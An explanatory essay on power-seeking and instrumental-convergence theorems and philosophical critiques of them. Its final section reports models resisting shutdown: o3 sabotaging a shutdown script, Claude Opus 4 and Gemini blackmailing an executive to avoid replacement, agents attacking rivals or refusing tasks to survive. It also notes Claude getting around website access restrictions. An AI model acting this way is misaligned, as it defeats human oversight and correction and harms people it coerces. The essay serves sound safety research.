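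A small average penalty therefore guarantees a small change in POWER, but a large penalty may only mean that the agent has made an irreversible choice. Penalizing such choices is an advantage for a designer who wants to prevent side effects. The link to POWER also helps to explain how AUP could discourage both side effects and power-seeking, since breaking a vase lowers an agent's POWER and escaping shutdown raises it. Turner had conjectured that AUP protected the green cells in SafeLife because disturbing them reduces POWER.

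However, the guarantee holds for the average over the whole distribution of goals, which 5 or 30 random draws only estimate, and for exact Q-values, which a learning agent doesn't have. It also covers only one step at a time, so it doesn't remove the problem of delayed effects that made model-free AUP fail Correction.

### The vase returns

In their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues also considered a robot moving through a room with a vase. They suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options. In the 2016 example, however, the optimal policy breaks the vase immediately.

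The commenter who described the one-way street also objected to this passage, arguing that if a reward function is indifferent to the vase, its optimal policies need not spare it. The commenter then offered their own pairing argument, which swaps the rewards of each state with an intact vase and the matching state with a broken one. The swap turns a function that favors an intact vase into one that favors a broken vase and leaves an indifferent function unchanged, so neither side has a majority.

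Turner replied that he meant only that most agents won't break the vase *immediately*. A robot that spares the vase can still break it later, but it can't repair the vase once broken. He acknowledged that the commenter had a point about whether very patient agents eventually break the vase.

A small example supports both. A robot enters the left side of a room and either breaks the vase on its way in or spares it. It can then walk to the right side and, if the vase is still whole, break it on the way. Let the discount factor be γ = 0.9, and suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 per step on the right with the vase broken, 0.5 per step on the left with the vase intact, and 0 otherwise. Sparing the vase and breaking it one step later gives a discounted return of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, while breaking it at once gives 9.

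Under the commenter's swap, the robot earns 1 per step on the right with the vase intact and 0.5 per step on the left with the vase broken. Sparing the vase is worth 9 and breaking it at once is worth 5. As the commenter argued, the original function favors a broken vase in the end and the swapped function favors an intact one, but both favor sparing it on the first step.

These results don't address the 2016 vase example, where the problem is that the agent gets the same reward whether or not the vase breaks. When every state gets its own random reward, a state with an intact vase and an otherwise identical state with a broken one almost never get exactly the same reward. But designers write reward functions over a few features, such as whether the box has arrived, and every state that shares those features gets the same reward.

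The four-state box task shows how much the choice of reward functions matters. The robot could stay in any of the four states forever. If each state has its own random reward and the robot is very patient, going straight is best only when the broken-vase state has the highest reward, so three in four reward functions spare the vase. But with any discounting, every reward function that gives some fixed reward for delivering the box makes the robot go straight through the vase.

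Turner shows in his dissertation that the tendencies carry over to feature-based rewards if the swap of outcomes used in the proof corresponds to a swap of features. A delivery reward doesn't depend on whether vases are intact or broken, so exchanging the two corresponds to no swap of features, and there is no majority in favor of keeping the vase intact.

In the theorems, an agent avoids shutdown and tends to leave vases alone at first because it would otherwise lose access to states that its reward function might value. The 2016 robot has no such states to lose, so the theorems and the vase example describe different reasons for acting.

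### Agents that don't optimize

The 2021 theorems apply only to optimal policies, which trained systems rarely follow. In his dissertation, Turner extended them to agents that fall very slightly short of optimal, but he noted that the permitted shortfall may be too small to matter in practice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimality altogether.

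They considered any procedure that takes in parameters, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. Such a procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed shuffle of its parameters turns every setting that favors the first set into one that favors the second. If there are n such shuffles, and the settings they produce don't overlap, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favor the second set as favor the first.

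Their introductory example is a simplified Pac-Man in which the player can die at once, finish with a cherry or finish with an apple. These endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which makes six possible settings. The table shows how several decision rules behave in these settings. A setting counts as a tie if the rule makes dying and getting a fruit equally likely.

| Decision rule | Settings that favor dying | Settings that favor a fruit | Ties |
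| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the best ending | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose the worst ending | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random among endings worth at least 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Choose an ending at random | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always die | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule favors dying, and it is the only one that isn't retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli proved that any rule that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes tends toward the larger set in the same way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had suggested that one way to avoid dangerous incentives is to build agents that don't maximize anything. The agent in the third row is a simple example, and it still never favors dying. Elsewhere, Turner gave imitation learning as an example of a method that a utility function can't redirect, because a system trained to copy people does what people do.

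The rules in the table choose among endings, which takes some competence. A player who presses buttons at random will soon run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compared choosing an ending at random to driving to a randomly chosen destination, and pressing random buttons to turning the steering wheel at random. The difference matters for their argument because a procedure might be retargetable over single actions but not over outcomes. If four of the five buttons at the start of a game are fatal, a procedure that is retargetable only over buttons will usually choose a fatal one.

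Their longer example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They first imagined a perfect planner whose reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room than if it has stayed, so most reward functions over screens make the planner leave.

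They then turned to learning algorithms and to rewards over features, which give a fixed number of points for each kind of item the player holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No choice of points makes it leave, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two values will send it out to get the sword. An algorithm such as Go-Explore, which can explore much of the level, should be even easier to redirect.

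This argument uses feature-based rewards, the kind designers actually write, whereas the 2021 count used rewards defined over whole states. It works because some items are outside the first room, so swapping two features changes where the player has to go. A reward for delivering a box has no second feature to swap, so whether the tendency appears for feature-based rewards depends on which features the designers choose.

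Turner and Tadepalli reasoned about how these algorithms would behave without training any, and they called their analysis of the game semi-formal. From it they speculated that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method has to be able to teach many different tasks. On that view, present systems are safe partly because they can't yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to seek power. The argument also relies on a broad notion of power, which counts a player who leaves a room to get a sword as gaining power because it can now reach more endings, even though it hasn't taken anything from anyone.

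They listed cases in which the results give no cause for concern or don't apply. An AI system might share its designers' aims, in which case the designers may want it to protect itself. Its decisions might not be retargetable, or might be retargetable only over single actions. They also couldn't yet apply their main theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, which probably describe the real world best.

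### An early overstatement

Turner's first forum post about the theorems claimed, without any conditions, that optimal policies tend to seek power, because he had misread one of his own results. AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out the error, and he corrected the post. Shah became a co-author of the published paper.

Turner later gave a counterexample that doesn't depend on how one defines power. An agent at a crossroads can go to a glade, where it stays forever, or to an oasis. From the oasis it has to go to a rock, and from there it can settle in the mountains or in a house. Any sensible definition would give the agent more power at the oasis than at the glade, because at the oasis it still has a choice to make.

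Now suppose that high rewards are more common than low ones, so that the chance of a state's reward being below r is r². With γ = 0.2, going to the glade is optimal for about 51% of reward functions. The glade gives the same reward at every step, and the median reward is about 0.71. Going to the oasis gives a weighted average of several rewards, which tends to be closer to the mean of 0.67. The agent discounts later rewards so heavily that the extra choice at the end doesn't make up the difference. With γ close to 1, it would, and the glade would be optimal for only about a third of reward functions.

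The published theorems state conditions under which the tendency to seek power holds. Turner and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that the results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

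## How far the theorems support the argument for catastrophe

The theorems show that, under certain conditions, most reward functions favor keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The argument for catastrophe concludes that people would permanently lose control. To support that conclusion, one would also have to show how much power agents would seek, what they would sacrifice for it and what goals they would actually have.

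The argument's five premises are that (1) the objective is incomplete, (2) the agent optimizes hard, (3) its rewards keep rising with resources and control, (4) people would resist losing resources and control, and (5) the agent would win a lasting victory.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that certain means are useful (Goal Realization) from the claim that agents are likely to pursue them (Goal Pursuit). He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. This is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue such means so far that humanity would permanently lose power if the agents succeeded.

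| Claim | The same claim about people and money | Premises involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal Realization | Money would help most people with many of their aims | 3 |
| Goal Pursuit | Most people try to earn some | 2 and 3 |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Most people would take over the world to get more | 1, 2 and 3 |

The last claim about people is false, both because they would fail and because, as Thorstad observes, most people find world domination rather unappealing.

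Premise 1 matters here because an agent may want power and still care about how taking it would harm others. Suppose a robot is 90% likely to finish its task, and could make success certain by taking control away from everyone. If success is worth 1 and the robot cares about nothing else, it takes control for the expected gain of 0.1. If it also counts people's loss of control as a loss of 0.2, it does not take control, even though doing so would help with the task just as much.

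Thorstad describes two ways this restraint could fail. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent counts the loss of human control as much less bad than it should, say 0.05 instead of 0.2. In *rapid swamping*, the value the agent gains from some other goal grows large enough to outweigh that loss. For example, a machine that gains 1 per paperclip would accept a loss of a million if control of the world's metal let it make a billion more paperclips.

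Thorstad accepts that training will often produce slightly wrong goals but doubts that it will produce goals as bad as these. In one experiment he discusses, an agent learned to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The agent had come to value keys for their own sake, so although it seemed to be gathering resources, its behavior is better evidence for premise 1 than for premise 3. Thorstad thinks a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, as Russell's imaginary machine did. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

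However, an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about behavior. Claude could presumably have explained why websites restrict access to their data, but in 2026 it got around such restrictions. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) distinguished understanding morality from being motivated by it, and argued that anyone who expects a superintelligent agent to lack the motivation has to give reasons. That seems fair, but expecting the agent to have the motivation also requires reasons.

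### What avoiding shutdown implies

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues support a different premise from the one the argument needs, which he calls *premise shifting*. Their theorems are largely about avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would help to explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity. This bears on premise 5, but doesn't show that an agent would try in the first place.

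Turner and colleagues gave no extended argument for their conjecture about gathering resources, and their definition of POWER doesn't supply one, since an agent might use its POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales.

Thorstad borrows three senses of disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales. People might live under the illegitimate power of machines, lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or lose their influence over how civilization develops. An agent could gain POWER without any of these happening.

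Even so, the theorems bear on more than premise 5. The reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown include ordinary ones, such as a reward for a tidy room. A robot can therefore have a reason to keep its owners away from the off switch even if it has no interest in ruling the world. This lends some support to the part of premise 3 that concerns control over the switch, and helps to explain how the conflict in premise 4 could start.

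How far the conflict would go is a separate question. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays on, with γ = 0.99, and at each step there is some chance that people will switch it off for good.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value to the robot |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 91 |
| 0.01% | 99 |
| 0 | 100 |

If hiding the switch cuts the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.01%, it nearly doubles the robot's expected reward. Taking control of everyone who might ever find the switch would then add only 1 more unit. If a failed attempt to take control meant immediate shutdown, the attempt would be worthwhile only with a better than 99% chance of success. A chance slightly above 50% would be enough if the robot couldn't hide the switch or protect itself in some other limited way. Depending on what else it can do, an agent can thus have a strong reason to resist shutdown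 and hardly any reason to disempower humanity.

### Dreamland

In the eight-state example from the theorems, shutdown is a single state. Thorstad imagines replacing it with Dreamland, a large group of states. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave it. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If the agent is very patient and each state has its own random reward between 0 and 1, the share of reward functions that make it best to end up in Dreamland depends on how many states Dreamland has.

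| States in Dreamland | Reward functions that favor it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 24% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 97% |

The agent has no more effect on the outside world with a hundred dream states than with one. But with a hundred, the argument that most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown also implies that most favor dreaming.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by teaching agents about it. He calls this a problem of *threat durability*, because a threat that people can easily fix is not very serious. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same and value them alike. He has considerable sympathy with this answer. But if the number of shutdown states doesn't matter, nobody can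 conclude much from there being only one.

The second answer can still work if defenders change what they count. Suppose the agent's goal concerns the outside world, such as how many boxes it delivers. All the dream states are then worth the same as shutdown, however many there are, while the states outside vary in value and some are better. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyzes *Montezuma's Revenge* in a similar way. The rewards depend on which items the player ends up holding, so extra rooms with nothing in them wouldn't attract the player.

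If this reply is right, Dreamland isn't an easy fix either, because it would attract only agents that valued some of the dream states for their own sake. But the reply adds to premise 3 the assumption that trained agents will have goals about the outside world. That seems likely for agents that people build to do useful work, but it's a claim about training and doesn't follow from counting reward functions.

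### Rearranged rewards and actual agents

A more basic doubt is whether anyone can learn about a particular agent by counting rearranged rewards. Thorstad describes an agent that shuts itself down because it assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states on the left, 1 to each of two states on the right, and 0 to the rest. Only one in eight rearrangements gives the 3 to shutdown, but Thorstad calls facts about the rearrangements *motivationally inert* because the agent acts on the values it has.

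Thorstad uses an example about himself to dispute one possible reading of the argument, that the agent could easily have had other values and so its designers were lucky. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he came close to having those values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 makes 24 possible arrangements, of which 18 favor a crime, but the longer list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

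The count makes more sense as a guess about an agent whose goals nobody knows. Developers are often in that position because they can't reliably determine a model's goals from its internal workings. But they know something about how they trained it, and a good guess would use that information. Thorstad's upbringing strongly discouraged robbery. Whether training discourages taking power from people as strongly is a question about premise 1, and the 2021 theorems can't be used to settle it because they don't model training.

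### What random desires favor

Even if an agent's goals were random, seeking power might not be the best way to achieve them. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow gave an imaginary superintelligent agent random desires and worked out which choices would be rational for it. The desires assign a number to every complete history of the world. The numbers are independent of one another, and each has the same expected value and is equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount.

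Gallow proved that, given any two complete plans with different expected consequences, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more plans, however, some are more likely than others to be the best, and he identified three tendencies.

The agent tends to leave less to chance. An act with ten possible outcomes is worth an average of their ten values, which is usually middling, so it's less likely to be the best or the worst option than an act with one certain outcome. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the most predictable of three acts is the best about 38% of the time, and the least predictable is the best about 29% of the time.

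An agent with random desires also tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others. If it knows what the prizes are, it waits unless today's is the best of the five, so it has an 80% chance of waiting.

Finally, the agent tends to preserve its desires. If it keeps them, it can choose between two prizes, but if it changes them, it will always pick the first. Keeping its desires therefore allows two possible histories, while changing them allows only one. If the three histories are equally likely to be the best, keeping its desires is the best choice two times in three.

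Even this last tendency is open to dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, training might still produce agents that protect their goals.

Gallow found no general tendency toward resources, technology or survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others start by playing Russian roulette. Wanting more choices can therefore make an agent risk its life. It is also unclear whether the agent would get rid of people, because they might force more decisions on it and their response to an attack would be hard to predict.

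The theorems also show only tendencies, and one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. For example, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, the forum version of Gallow's draft, thought Gallow had compared the wrong things. Two complete plans can be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all the best plans start the same way. The commenter imagined an agent that makes small changes to the world over a million steps and can use one step to improve its technology, which makes each later change larger. Most goals would then favor starting with the improvement. Gallow replied that there are more such plans, which favors them, but that they are less predictable, which counts against them, and he had no idea which effect would be larger.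 The commenter answered that one could remove both effects by making the world predictable and keeping the number of actions the same.

A simple case supports the commenter. Suppose an agent has 20 steps to move a dial from 0 to a target somewhere between −100 and 100, with every target equally likely. Each step moves the dial by 1, but if the agent uses the first step to get a better tool, each of the remaining 19 steps moves it by 10. The agent can then get the dial within 10 of any target. Without the tool, it can't move the dial more than 20 from 0, so it misses by more than 10 whenever the target is more than 30 from 0. Getting the tool is therefore better for at least 70% of targets.

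The result depends on the agent valuing similar outcomes similarly, so that a near miss is almost as good as a hit. Gallow assumed that the agent doesn't value outcomes this way, and another commenter objected that real goals would strongly violate his assumption. If an agent does value similar outcomes similarly, premise 3 looks more plausible than Gallow allows, at least for tools that the agent gives up little to get. But a better tool for turning a dial takes nothing from anyone, so the example isn't evidence for or against premise 4.

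### When power is nearly absolute

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, tried to state what is right about the thesis. He treated power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. His random agent maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn without favoring any outcome. Such an agent is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first lets it produce every set of probabilities that the second does, and others as well.

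The result is stronger when the extra power helps with every goal. Suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can give any one outcome a 50% chance, leaving the others at 25% each. In a strong position, it can give any one outcome an 80% chance, leaving the others at 10% each. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better in the strong position.

The agent would also take risks to move from the weak position to the strong one. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent, the weak position is worth 0.625 and the strong one 0.85, so it would accept up to about a 26% risk of the worst outcome to make the move.

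Tarsney argues that survival fits this pattern, because an agent that survives could usually bring about the same outcomes as its destruction by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power fit it less neatly, since no resource helps with everything. These results support premise 3, but in most real choices each option opens some possibilities and closes others.

Tarsney proves that no such ranking covers every choice, because different goals call for different kinds of power. Some choices can't be predicted without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine at about 11% each. Another lets it raise the chance of any one of them to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and hates one prefers the first action, because it can rule out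 the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one prefers the second, because it gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%.

The uncertainty mostly disappears when one option is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be worth more to any agent, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. So Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining that much power, unless seeking it requires large sacrifices or they already expect to do very well without it. If even the strongest agents live among others about as strong, seeking power is very risky and can rule out pleasant alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

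Premises 3 and 5 are therefore connected. An agent has most reason to try to take over when it's likely to win, as the table of shutdown risks also suggests. Evidence about whether AI systems could defeat people would strengthen or weaken both premises together.

Under Tarsney's definition, an agent can have power without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is premise 4. Tarsney also leaves open whether the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random, and how hard it will be to give them good ones.

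### Reward and what agents learn to want

Turner had begun to doubt part of his own framework by September 2021. On AXRP, he said that objective maximization seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from a transformative AI agent.

Turner had already argued about optimal policies with the AI researcher Richard Ngo on a forum. Ngo held that the best possible policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power, so studying it could mislead people about real agents. Turner replied that simplified models are a good place to start, as when physicists imagine a spherical cow. He later wrote that Ngo had been right and that not listening to him was a serious error.

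Turner also doubts that an agent trained with reward will necessarily seek reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processes led the robot to do that. Turner argues that the robot may come to care about putting trash away rather than about the button. If it later works out that it could press the button itself, it may decide not to, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of putting trash away.

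He compares this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes without making that their main aim. He has since qualified his claim for language models, which learn from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins and so may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen.

If Turner is right, premises 1 and 2 can't be inferred from a reward function alone. A robot with no reward for sparing vases might still learn to avoid them, perhaps because its training rewarded careful driving. It might also learn to pursue something its designers never rewarded, as the agent that collected keys did.

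Instrumental convergence could still apply to whatever the robot does learn to want. On Turner's own account, the robot protects its interest in trash by refusing to press the button. His collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that it would probably also want control over the button, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose plans based on an internal goal, such as how many diamonds a plan produces. The theorems don't show which goals training produces.

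In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár defined the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of them. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

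The reasoning resembles the earlier counts but applies only to the values that training leaves undetermined. Suppose training fixes how an agent values every place it has visited. The agent then enters a new building, where it can shut down or stay for good in any of four rooms. If training doesn't affect how the agent values these five outcomes, every ranking of them fits its training equally well. Shutdown comes first in a fifth of the rankings, so a patient agent with a randomly chosen compatible goal avoids shutdown 80% of the time.

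This improves on drawing entire reward functions at random, and it addresses premise 3 for trained agents. But it still treats whatever training leaves open as more or less random, when an agent that had accepted shutdown in a thousand other buildings might well accept it in this one. A commenter on Gallow's forum draft argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weigh goals is by how likely actual training is to produce them, and that it's far from obvious that the likely ones are dangerous. Thorstad adds that Krakovna and Kramár's result concerns shutdown and keeping options open, not the pursuit of power.

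### Experiments on trained models

Researchers can study what real training produces by testing language models. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models simple math problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The model could disable the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script 79 times in 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and seven times when it was given that instruction.

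Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, because it had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When they told it explicitly that the shutdown took precedence, the sabotage stopped. Palisade later reported that several other models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when clearly instructed not to.

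The two explanations are more similar than they seem. If o3 disabled the script so that it could finish the problems, it was treating survival as a means of completing its task, much as Omohundro's chess robot does. This is some evidence for Goal Pursuit, and so for premises 2 and 3. But just one clear sentence made o3 give up the task, which suggests that it wasn't optimizing as hard as premise 2 requires.

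An Anthropic experiment from the same year is more relevant to premise 4, because a person was an obstacle to the model. The researchers gave models access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

The researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious move and few others were available, and a model might have treated it as a story. In another version, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Playing along with a test is therefore a poor explanation for the blackmail, though what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behavior.

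The incidents Anthropic reported in the fall of 2026, such as the model's search for money, happened outside such staged scenarios. But they don't show how much a model would take if its task didn't limit what it needed.

Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami came closer to answering that question in 2025 with a simulated world in which language-model agents needed energy to survive. The agents could share energy, reproduce or attack each other, and nobody told them to value survival. Under extreme scarcity, the attack rate exceeded 80% in the strongest models. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly zone, compliance fell from 100% to as low as 33%.

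Agents that refuse a task to stay alive aren't using survival as a means to that task. They may have been imitating the people and fictional characters in their training text, who usually avoid death. Imitation could be dangerous too, but the danger would differ from the one in premise 3, and the agents might imitate human restraint as well as human fear. When energy was plentiful, the same kinds of agents often shared it.
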